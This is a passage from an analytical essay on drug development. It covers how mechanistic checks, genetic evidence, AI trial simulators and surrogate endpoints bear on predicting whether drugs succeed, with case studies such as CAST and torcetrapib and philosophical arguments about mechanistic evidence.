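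Deciding how much target engagement a disease requires is often the hardest part. According to *Quantifying the probability of pharmacological success to inform compound progression decisions*, companies often have to guess from animal work, genetics and population studies. Exscientia ran into this problem with EXS-21546, which clearly acted on its receptor but probably not enough.

The first three links are the easiest to check, but most of the risk may lie elsewhere. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of getting through each of them and, as in the earlier examples, a 40% chance that its target matters. Its chance of working is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 29%. A perfect check on the first three links would raise that to 40% for the drugs that passed, while a perfect check on the fourth alone would raise it to 73%. A company has less to gain from checking the first three links if its molecules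 are already likely to get through them.

### Pfizer's 44 programmes

Pfizer reviewed 44 of its programmes that reached a Phase 2 decision between 2005 and 2009. Its researchers assessed how much evidence each programme had produced on exposure, binding and activity, which they called the three pillars of survival. The figures in the table come from Zhu, except for the middle row, which is calculated by subtracting the other reported figures.

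| Evidence on the first three links | Programmes | Advanced to Phase 3 | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three shown | 14 | 8 | 57% (29% to 82%) |
| In between | 18 | 2 | 11% (1% to 35%) |
| None, or only partial | 12 | 0 | 0% (0% to 26%) |

If the evidence made no difference, the first group would get eight or more of the ten successes only about once in 1,800 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for this pattern. Of the programmes that advanced, 80% had shown all three links, compared with 18% of those that stopped. Showing all three multiplied the odds of advancing by about 4.5 (95% interval 2 to 10), while the invented check in the section on selection multiplied the odds of success by only 1.8.

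But the outcome measured here is Pfizer's decision to start Phase 3, which does not show that the drug worked. The people who made those decisions had seen the same measurements and may have been more willing to back a drug with well-documented pharmacology. The reviewers also judged the evidence after they knew which programmes had advanced.

The difference is also suspiciously large. If 57% is the success rate for drugs that act on their targets as intended, and other drugs never succeed, then only about 12% of the remaining 30 drugs acted as intended. That seems low for compounds that had already reached Phase 2. More likely, the programmes with complete evidence also had better targets. Researchers who have studied a protein for years are more likely to have a tracer and a reliable marker for it, and to know whether it matters in the disease.

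Another of Pfizer's findings is less open to these objections. In 43% of cases, the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had properly tested the mechanism, so after spending years getting those drugs into patients, the company still didn't know whether the idea behind them was wrong. *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder* gives an example from another company, Bionomics, whose drug BNC210 failed a Phase 2 trial because too little of it got into patients' bodies. That failure is almost no evidence about whether the drug's target matters in the disorder.

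### AstraZeneca before and after 2011

AstraZeneca went further and changed how it chose drugs after reviewing its projects from 2005 to 2010. It found that lack of benefit had ended 57% of the projects that closed in Phase 2a and 88% of those that closed in Phase 2b, according to *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome*. From 2011, it asked its teams to show that each project had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The share of candidates getting from selection to the end of Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

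This is the most impressive number in the literature on early checks, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison at one company, reported by staff who owned shares in it. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Six decades of evidence* that AstraZeneca changed its target validation, dose modelling, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing together, so nobody can tell which change helped. Their objection is sound, although they were answering a critic who had cited the AstraZeneca figures, and several of them work for groups that campaign against animal testing.

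AstraZeneca changed its strategy because its success rate in 2005–2010 was below the industry average. A company that reforms after a run of failures will usually improve somewhat even if the reforms do nothing, because part of the bad run was luck.

The 19% presumably combines the pass rates of different drugs at different stages, since a drug chosen in 2012 would rarely have finished Phase 3 by 2016. If so, many of the drugs in Phase 3 in those years had been chosen before the new system existed. Multiplying pass rates across stages also makes a moderate improvement look dramatic. If the pass rate rose by a factor of 1.5 at each of four stages, from animal tests to Phase 3, overall success would rise about fivefold.

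AstraZeneca may also have worked on easier problems. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) credited the company with publishing its figures, but noted that they covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and suggested that novel biology would be a more informative test. A company can raise its success rate by avoiding risky targets, which may not benefit patients.

The industry's record offers a rough test of improving the first link, exposure, alone. According to figures that Filipova and colleagues cite, problems with how the body handles a drug caused about 40% of failures in 1991 and less than 10% by 2000. Yet in their own review of six decades, between 80% and 91% of drugs that entered trials failed, and the rate was highest in the 2000s and 2010s. Drugs that would once have failed for lack of exposure may have lasted long enough to fail for lack of benefit. Companies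 also moved on to harder diseases and faced stricter regulators, so better exposure may have helped even though the overall failure rate did not fall.

### Genetic evidence that a target matters

Genetics is one of the few ways to test the fourth link before a trial. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes the gene's protein more or less active, so their health gives a rough idea of what a drug acting on that protein would do over a lifetime. The evidence comes mainly from Mendelian diseases, in which a fault in a single gene causes the illness, and from genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many thousands of people to find places where those with a common disease tend to differ.

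Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, matched genetic evidence against a commercial database of drug programmes begun since 2000. They analysed 29,476 pairs, each consisting of a drug target and the disease a company hoped to treat with it. They counted a pair as supported if genetic studies had linked the same gene to the same or a very similar disease, and 7.3% of pairs qualified. Among drugs that entered trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as those without.

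Genetic support helped mostly in the later phases. It raised the chance of passing Phase 1 by about 8%, of passing Phase 2 by 57%, and of getting from Phase 3 to approval by 28%. AI-discovered drugs have shown nearly the reverse pattern. The genetic results fit the view that Phase 1 mostly tests molecules and Phase 2 mostly tests targets.

Two studies have updated the estimate. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, rebuilt the analysis with open software and then substituted other data. Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, drew on about 100,000 genome-wide studies.

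| Study | Trial records | Success with genetic support, relative to without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Minikel and colleagues | Commercial database | 2.6 (2.3 to 3.0) |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | The same database | 2.6 (2.4 to 2.9) |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | One curated open source | 2.9 (2.7 to 3.2) |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Several open sources pooled | 1.5 (1.5 to 1.5) |
| Tsepilov and colleagues | An open drug database | 2.8 (2.5 to 3.1) |

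The low figure comes from a much broader and less careful list of the drugs companies had tried for each disease. More than a third of the drug-disease pairs in that list counted as successes, compared with about one in seven earlier, which leaves less room for any group to do better. The figure near 2.6 is therefore more credible. But these studies look back at many of the same drugs, so their agreement shows that the calculation is reliable but doesn't show that choosing targets by genetics caused the extra successes.

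Easier diseases explain some of the difference. When Tsepilov and colleagues adjusted for the type of disease and the size of the genetic studies, the odds ratio fell from 3.6 to 3.1. Many pairs also share the same targets. In the 2024 data, 42 targets accounted for 39% of launched pairs, so there are fewer independent tests than pairs, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a successful drug encourages researchers to study the genetics of its target. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* raises this possibility, but notes that an older analysis still found a ratio of 1.8 using only genome-wide studies, which scan all genes regardless of which ones interest drug companies.

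The harder objection is that companies had mostly not used the genetic evidence, because researchers discovered most of it after the programmes began, as Minikel and colleagues found. This timing removes one bias, since a company can't have put extra effort into a drug because of evidence it didn't have. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that it also leaves open how much a company would gain by using genetic evidence to choose targets. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, came closest to an answer by testing whether genetic evidence predicted later successes, and found that it did for Mendelian diseases.

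AstraZeneca's own projects show a similar pattern. *Assessing drug target suitability using TargetMine* reports that 73% of the company's Phase 2 projects with a genetic link were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43% of those without one. The comparison is weak because it groups unfinished projects with successful ones, and newer projects are more likely both to be unfinished and to have genetic evidence.

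Minikel and colleagues did not check the direction of the effect, so they would have counted a drug that blocks a protein as supported even if the genetics suggested boosting it. This probably makes genetics look less useful than it is. Tsepilov and colleagues looked for stronger kinds of evidence and found a ratio of 4.8 for targets where the variant changes the protein itself and the gene affects two to five broad areas of disease. But they found that combination by searching the same records they used to measure its ratio, so the winner's curse applies and the ratio will probably be lower for future drugs.

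If 10% of drugs without genetic support succeed, a ratio of 2.6 means that 26% of drugs with it will succeed, and about three in four will still fail. A genetic link also does not make a gene a good target. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues counted 645 genes that recent genome-wide studies had newly linked to the disease. Only two of them were targets of launched drugs, compared with four of 19 genes that cause Mendelian forms of diabetes.

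### Catching failures early and learning from late ones

Early checks can save a company from running a trial that would fail and help it understand one that has failed, but these benefits have different costs.

A check saves trials only if the company drops the drugs that fail it, and some of those drugs would have worked. Suppose a check performs as well as Pfizer's figures suggest, passing 80% of the drugs that would work and 18% of those that wouldn't. Of 100 candidates, 30 of which would work, it would pass about 37, including 24 that work. About two thirds of the remaining trials would then succeed, instead of 30%. The company would avoid about 63 trials but lose six working drugs. If a working drug is worth five times as much as a trial costs, the company could spend up to about a third of the cost of a trial on each check. If a working drug is worth more than about 10.6 trials, the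 company would do better to run all the trials, if it has the money and the patients.

To understand a failure, the company only has to take the measurements during the trial, without rejecting any molecules based on them, so it loses no good drugs. In the earlier example where half of all molecules are good enough, a failed Phase 2 trial still left a 29% chance that the target matters, so a company with a second molecule for that target might reasonably try again. Confirming that the first drug blocked the target cut the chance to 12%, which makes a second trial much harder to justify. For a company like Insilico, which has several molecules aimed at TNIK, that confirmation could be worth more than the trial.

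The same measurements help anyone tracking a model's results, because they make it possible to judge the model that picks targets separately from the one that designs molecules. Suppose the share of targets that matter to the disease drops from 40% to 30%. Detecting that drop from successes and failures alone would take about 850 Phase 2 trials, because failures caused by poor molecules obscure much of the change. Excluding drugs that never acted on their targets would reduce the number to about 610, which is still far more trials than any one company will run with one model.

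The second benefit also rests on firmer evidence. A trial is plainly harder to interpret if nobody measured whether the drug acted, whereas the claim that checks predict success depends on comparing programmes that differed in many other ways. *Derisking Phase II Clinical Trials in Heart Failure* likewise treats showing that a drug has its intended biological effect in patients as a primary goal of Phase 2, but acknowledges that this can't fully predict Phase 3 results.

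*PET in the characterization of immune diseases and development of therapeutics* notes that many patients are unwilling to give tissue samples, which is a practical obstacle to checking mechanism. A measurement can also mislead if the drug disturbs the marker directly, as VRG50635 may have done with neurofilament in ALS.

### What the checks offer for targets that AI proposes

An AI-proposed target may have no genetic support, especially if the developers told the software to look for something new. This is only weak evidence against the target. In the 2024 data, only 6.9% of the pairs that had reached trials had genetic support. If supported pairs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed, they account for about one success in six, so a company that insisted on genetic evidence would give up most of the drugs that work. If about 10% of unsupported drugs succeed, learning that a target has no support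 lowers its odds by only about a tenth.

The reason a target lacks genetic support also matters. Large genetic studies of the disease may have found nothing near the gene, which is mild evidence against the target. A rare disease may have no large studies at all. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* adds that turning a genetic signal into a usable target is harder for less-explored genes.

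Developers can look for targets that are both new and supported by genetic evidence. Minikel and colleagues estimated that companies had tested in people only 1.1% of the gene–disease pairs with genetic support. Many of the remaining pairs will involve targets that drugs can't reach or that turn out not to help. But software that searched among these pairs could still propose untried targets with some evidence that people could inspect.

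Genetic evidence loses some of its value as a check if the software has already used it. The ratio of 2.6 comes from targets that companies mostly chose for other reasons. PandaOmics and similar tools include genetic data in their scores, so a high-ranking target will often have genetic support because that support helped raise its rank. A reviewer who then finds the support has not found an independent reason to believe in the target. The search will also tend to select genes whose genetic evidence wrongly supports them as targets.

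Software has not yet been shown to interpret genetic evidence better than a simple rule does. A genome-wide study usually identifies a stretch of DNA containing several genes, and someone has to decide which of them matters. Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery*, compared three ways of choosing the gene, using 992 target-disease pairs whose drugs had either reached the market or failed. They adjusted for how popular each target already was with drug companies.

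| Method of choosing the gene | Odds ratio for a launched drug (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Take the gene nearest to the strongest signal | 3.8 (2.6 to 5.5) |
| Use a machine-learning score that combines several kinds of evidence | 3.4 (2.4 to 4.9) |
| Take a gene whose activity appears to depend on the same variant | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.5) |

The machine-learning score did no better than taking the nearest gene, even though its developers had trained it partly on evidence from known drugs, which should have given it an advantage. The gene-activity method did worse. When it picked a gene other than the nearest one, only one of 34 targets had led to a launched drug. These results show that a sophisticated score needs testing against a crude one before anyone relies on it. They don't show that PandaOmics ranks targets poorly, because it uses gene activity differently, by comparing diseased tissue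 with healthy tissue. Newer methods that Ji and colleagues did not test, including some based on language models, may do better.

The first three links can be tested wherever the target came from, but testing is harder when the target is new. The developers of zasocitinib could draw on years of research into TYK2, including trials that showed roughly how much blocking helps. A company with a new target may have to invent its own tracer or marker, and it has no earlier drug to show how much blocking is enough. Mechanistic checks therefore tend to be least developed for new targets, where they are most needed.

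### Simulating a trial before running it

Some companies now offer to predict a trial's outcome by simulating the trial. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* (2026), a Reuters story, describes BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up that builds virtual patients from DNA sequences, matches them to a trial's entry criteria and simulates their treatment with a model of the drug. Some of these simulations take a month or less. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, so even a modest ability to predict which trials will fail would be valuable.

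In July 2026, Reuters received BioinvestGPT's predictions for several prominent trials that had not yet reported. By early October, five of the six results had matched its predictions. It correctly predicted that Novartis's drug for a rare muscular dystrophy would fail, although the company's chief executive had forecast peak sales of $5 billion a year. It also correctly predicted that a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck would succeed.

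Giving the predictions to a journalist in advance was good practice because it prevented the company from reporting only its successes. But six predictions is a small sample. Someone tossing a coin would get at least five right about one time in nine, and the 95% interval for the company's accuracy runs from 36% to nearly 100%. The company may also have chosen trials that it found easy to predict. Prominent late-stage drugs have published Phase 2 results, so a careful reader might have done as well without a simulation. A fair test would compare the software with such a reader on the same trials.

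Showing that a forecaster is right 80% of the time, when a simpler method is right 60% of the time, takes about 42 predictions. Developers can test a forecaster on anyone's trials, including ones about to report, without waiting years for their own drugs to reach patients. This makes forecasts much easier to check than designs. If developers had to publish a probability of success for each trial in advance, outsiders could learn within a year or two whether a simulator was any good.

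BioinvestGPT's co-founder told Reuters that the company can pinpoint why a drug is effective and safe. Even a good record of predictions wouldn't establish that, just as baricitinib's success didn't show that BenevolentAI had understood why the drug would help. A good record on well-studied drugs also wouldn't show that the simulator can judge a new target, where there is less data to build on. Niazi similarly warns that tests designed for ordinary simulation software don't adequately catch problems in AI models, such as misjudged uncertainty or data unlike the training set.

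Drug makers are still cautious. A McKinsey partner told Reuters that they were "dipping their toes" into trial modelling, for instance to assess a drug before committing money to it. In autumn 2026, American health regulators announced measures to speed up trials, which a federal official said could help create a path for predictive AI in clinical development.

### Where regulators already count mechanistic evidence

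Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the two trials it traditionally expected. Under the agency's September 2023 draft guidance, evidence about a drug's mechanism can count as confirmatory. In early 2026, FDA leaders said that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default.

Mechanistic evidence is much weaker confirmation than a second trial. A successful trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 36 if the trial has 90% power and a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial. Pfizer's three links together multiplied the odds of advancing by 4.5, which is probably an overestimate. Suppose a drug starts with a 10% chance of working. One successful trial raises that to 80%. Adding mechanistic evidence of Pfizer's strength then raises it to about 95%, while a second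 successful trial would raise it to more than 99%. If the drug starts with an even chance, one successful trial alone raises it to 97%, and the choice of confirmation matters much less.

Randomised trials are impossible for treatments that only a handful of people could ever use, such as a gene edit made for one child's mutation. For these, FDA officials described a "plausible mechanism" pathway in November 2025 and followed it with draft guidance in February 2026. A developer has to identify the biological fault that causes the disease and show that the treatment acted on it. This evidence makes up for the missing comparison group, but patients must also do better than doctors would expect from the known course of the disease.

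A drug aimed at an AI-proposed target in a common disease would rarely qualify for this pathway. The FDA can accept so few patients because doctors already know what causes the disease, but for a target like TNIK in lung scarring, researchers need the trial to find out whether the target causes the disease.

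## Trials in which plausible mechanisms misled, and the case for outcomes alone

Doctors are sometimes confident but wrong about what causes a disease. In the 1980s, cardiologists thought they knew what was killing many people in the months after a heart attack, and the drugs they prescribed on that basis made those patients more likely to die.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and an extra beat can set off the chaotic rhythm that kills them. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) reports that more than 250,000 Americans a year took these drugs after heart attacks before a large trial tested whether they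 saved lives.

That trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), began enrolling patients in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither the doctors nor the patients knew who was taking which. So every patient in the comparison had already passed a mechanistic check.

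The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. NEJM Clinician's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final totals after an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

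The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. If the 250,000 people taking them in ordinary practice had faced the same added risk, about 12,000 would have died from the treatment within ten months. The real number may be lower, since CAST enrolled patients at unusually high risk.

The investigators did not know why the drugs killed people. The usual explanation today is that both drugs slow electrical signals in the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, a slow signal can circle back and start a fatal rhythm, so the drugs removed the extra beats that doctors could count while making the dangerous rhythm more likely. Milder problems, such as fainting and non-fatal bouts of rapid heartbeat, were equally common in both groups, so only the deaths revealed the danger.

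A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the study longer. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

### A drug that raised good cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. The drug torcetrapib was meant to raise HDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles.

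*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial in 15,067 people. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half took atorvastatin alone. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, had fallen by 25%, so the drug looked excellent by either measure.

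But patients on torcetrapib died at a rate 58% higher than patients not taking it (95% interval 14% to 119%), and had major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, at a rate 25% higher (9% to 44%). The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but NEJM Clinician reports that they stopped after a median of 550 days. A trial needs roughly 150 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a 58% increase, so a trial of this kind needs thousands of people even when the harm is large.

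Torcetrapib also had unintended effects. It raised blood pressure by 5.4 points, lowered potassium and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die, which counts against the most obvious explanation for the extra deaths. Deaths were more common among patients with larger falls in potassium, which fits a hormonal effect, though the researchers only looked for that pattern afterwards. Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Later trials of other CETP blockers found no such rise in deaths, so the harm probably came from torcetrapib itself rather than from blocking CETP. Those drugs also did little or nothing to prevent heart attacks, which suggests that raising HDL was a poor goal.

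Artery scans gave a better indication than the blood tests. In an editorial published with the trial, Rader recalls imaging studies in which torcetrapib had no effect on the progression of artery disease. Those results came out just after the main trial had stopped. They would have been a good reason to doubt the drug's benefit, but not to expect deaths.

### How a marker can improve while patients get worse

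Some markers accompany a disease without causing the harm. In an example from Fleming and Powers, pregnant women with HIV are less likely to infect their babies if they have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. But a drug that boosted CD4 cells late in pregnancy would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood affects both her CD4 count and the baby's risk.

Other markers lie on only one of several paths to the outcome. In a Swedish trial of two whooping cough vaccines, the vaccine that produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures prevented only 58% of cases, compared with 85% for the other. The better vaccine probably worked partly through antibodies that those two tests didn't measure.

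Researchers can also be misled by measuring a drug's effect at the wrong time. At 60 and 90 minutes, reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug, had restored blood flow to the heart in more patients than an older drug had. But in a trial of 15,000 people, a slightly higher share of patients died on reteplase (7.4%) than on the older drug (7.2%). When researchers went back to the earlier data, they found that reteplase had restored flow in fewer patients at 30 minutes, which may be when flow matters most.

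And no marker for the intended effect will pick up what a drug does elsewhere in the body, as CAST and torcetrapib showed.

Fleming and Powers rank endpoints in four levels. The first is direct measures of how patients feel, function or survive. The second is surrogates that trials have validated for a particular disease and type of drug, the third is surrogates that are reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the fourth is markers that show only that a drug is biologically active. They put FVC, the lung measurement that made rentosertib look promising, in the fourth level. Companies still rely on FVC in lung-scarring trials because a trial that counted deaths would have to be much larger.

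### The surrogate paradox in numbers

Statisticians call it a **surrogate paradox** when a drug improves a marker and patients with a better marker do better, but the drug still harms patients overall. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo. The drug gives more people a healthy marker, but through another pathway it also raises the risk of death by three percentage points for everyone who takes it.

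| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| People with a healthy marker | 500 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (4%) | 56 (7%) |
| People with an unhealthy marker | 500 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 50 (10%) | 26 (13%) |
| All deaths | 70 (7%) | 82 (8.2%) |

In both groups, people with a healthy marker are much less likely to die. The drug would have cut deaths from 70 to 52 without the added risk, but that risk brings the total to 82.

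A trial needs only about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the marker. To have the same chance of detecting the extra deaths, it needs about 7,600 in each group, almost exactly as many as the torcetrapib trial had. This is why surrogate markers are so tempting, and why harms of this kind can go unnoticed for years.

The paradox can occur without a side effect. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that it can occur even when improving the marker benefits patients on average. Suppose the marker affects the risk of death in only 100 of every 1,000 people. Their risk is 10% with a healthy marker and 50% with an unhealthy one, while everyone else's is 5% either way. A drug that acts only through the marker raises the share with a healthy marker from 50% to 90% among the 900 but lowers it from 80%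 to 20% among the 100. Overall, the number of people with a healthy marker rises from 530 to 830, but deaths rise from 63 to 87 because the drug worsens the marker among the people whose risk depends on it.

### Prentice's criteria and their limits

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for when a marker can replace an outcome. The aim was that any test of whether a drug affects the marker should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out four criteria:

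1. The drug changes the outcome.
2. The drug changes the marker.
3. The outcome depends on the marker.
4. Among people with the same marker value, the outcome doesn't depend on whether they took the drug.

If T is the outcome, S the marker and Z the treatment, the fourth criterion says that

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

so the marker has to account for everything the drug does to the outcome. Both invented drugs fail this test. In the table, for example, people with a healthy marker have a 4% risk of death on the placebo and 7% on the drug.

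The criteria would therefore have exposed both drugs, but applying them requires data on deaths, and researchers who have that data no longer need the surrogate for that drug. A marker that passes for one treatment may also fail for another. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the fourth criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since few drugs do only one thing. That criterion is also hard to verify. With 1,000 people in each group, a comparison of those with healthy markers would miss the difference between 4% and 7% about a third of the time, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the marker had passed.

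Passing the criteria doesn't prove that the marker carries the drug's effect either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria don't account for factors that influence both the marker and the outcome, such as a patient's general health. The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

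Later statisticians asked only for protection against harm. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. People with better marker values must do better, the drug must shift the whole range of marker values upwards, and people on the drug must do at least as well as people on the placebo who have the same marker value. The last condition allows a drug to have benefits that the marker misses, but not harms.

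Researchers can still check these conditions only in a trial that measured the outcome, and must then assume that they hold in the next one. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) simulate many ways the link between marker and outcome could differ in the new trial, to find how large the difference must be before the drug does harm. In the invented trial, any added risk above 1.8 percentage points would outweigh the benefit. If experts think a new drug could plausibly add that much risk, the marker isn't safe to rely on.

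New molecules are particularly hard to judge by surrogate markers such as cholesterol. The link between cholesterol and heart attacks may be the same for every drug, but each molecule has its own effects elsewhere in the body, and trials of other molecules will not have measured them. A design model that learns from surrogate results will also tend to propose drugs that improve the marker by any route, much as a generator exploits a flaw in its scoring model.

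### What happened to cancer drugs approved on surrogates

American regulators have tested surrogates on a large scale. Since 1992, the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases if they improve a surrogate reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Companies must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, usually because tumours shrank or grew more slowly.

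In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals, each for one drug in one type of cancer, for more than five years. In 20 cases (43%), later trials showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. In 19 they didn't, and in seven there was no answer yet. Among the 39 approvals with an answer, the surrogate correctly predicted a benefit to patients about half the time.

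The FDA nevertheless gave regular approval in 29 of the 46 cases. Of the 48 conversions to regular approval that Liu and colleagues found between 2013 and 2023, only 19 relied on longer survival. Another 28 relied on tumour shrinkage or on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live before their cancer gets worse, so the FDA was using one surrogate to confirm another. One drug received regular approval despite a negative trial.

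In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) judged 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020 by survival alone. They found a benefit in 27, none in 30, and no clear answer in 33. But they also estimated that some 179,000 people on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people, gained about 76,000 years of life in total by getting these drugs early, an average of five months each. Three approvals accounted for 68% of the gain, and four seem to have shortened lives.

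These results support both sides. Most approvals showed no survival benefit, yet early access probably did more good than harm because a few of the drugs were very good. Requiring outcome data before approval would have delayed those few too, but it would also have saved Medicare part of the $20 billion it spent on early access, more than half of which went to drugs with no survival benefit.

A drug can also help patients even if a trial doesn't show longer survival. Cliff told the AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that in slower-growing cancers, treatments patients receive later can affect survival, which may hide a drug's benefit. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that for most of the drugs studied, patients who received them in ordinary practice did better than patients on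 existing treatments. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because doctors may give new drugs to healthier patients. Most of the research team also works for Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

Sometimes a drug did well on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, but patients taking it had worse survival than those on another treatment. The FDA approved olaparib for a group of ovarian cancers in 2014 after tumours shrank in a trial of 137 patients with no comparison group. According to *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review*, a later randomised trial in 266 patients found worse survival on olaparib than on chemotherapy, and the company withdrew that use. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that the 30 cancer approvals withdrawn by August 2024 had lasted a median of 3.8 years before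 withdrawal.

These studies cover only drugs that passed, so nobody knows how many drugs failed to shrink tumours but would have lengthened lives.

### The argument that outcomes are enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations. London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can use theory to justify a bridge because they understand the relevant forces almost completely. Doctors understand disease far less well, and the finding that a treatment works is often more secure than any account of why. For example, psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure how it acts.

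London also argues that demanding explanations can do harm because it favors treatments with a persuasive story. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast and surrounding tissue as possible, believing this would stop cancer returning, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. Doctors gave women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants, based on a theory that trials later refuted. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in the hope of preventing it, but they developed cancer and died at higher rates than people who did not take the supplements.

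London concludes from this that regulators should judge an AI system by its accuracy at a specific task and restrict it to that task. If an opaque system diagnoses disease more accurately than a transparent one, choosing the transparent one leaves more patients undiagnosed.

The argument is strong for diagnosis, where outcomes are easy to check. Researchers can test a system that reads eye scans in a day, using thousands of images with known diagnoses. But they might need 182 finished Phase 2 trials to detect a ten-point fall in the success rate of a system that designs drugs. London's standard therefore suits the individual drug, which gets its own large trial, much better than the model that designed it.

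Even in diagnosis, accuracy on past cases can mislead. One network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. They were, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but using the network to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered them. London replies that the network accurately predicted deaths under existing practice, and that the error lay in using it for a different purpose. That is right, but researchers noticed the problem because they could read the same pattern in a more transparent model.

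### The argument that mechanism matters too

In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argue instead that medicine normally needs both evidence that two things go together and evidence of a mechanism linking them to establish that one causes the other.

Williamson (2019) explains in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* that evidence of a mechanism helps rule out non-causal explanations for a correlation, such as chance, a hidden common cause, or differences in how doctors treat or measure the two groups. For instance, two large studies linked the heaviest mobile phone use with certain cancers, but the World Health Organization's cancer agency found only weak evidence of any mechanism. It judged chance or bias the most likely explanation and did not consider the link established.

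This view conflicts with evidence-based medicine, the movement that ranks kinds of evidence by reliability. One of its best-known rankings, from a centre in Oxford, puts reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom. Williamson thinks that is a mistake. In his view, researchers have to establish that some mechanism exists, but they don't need to know its details, and randomised trials can provide evidence for it.

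Some critics of the thesis think either kind of evidence can be enough by itself. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the original claim ambiguous about which mechanism researchers need evidence of and how much evidence they need, and defends only weaker versions of the claim. The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the heart drugs in CAST to argue that statistical evidence is better than mechanistic evidence. According to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias*, Bennett Holman replies that the case mainly shows how drug companies' money distorted the evidence doctors saw, so it can't settle which kind of evidence is better.

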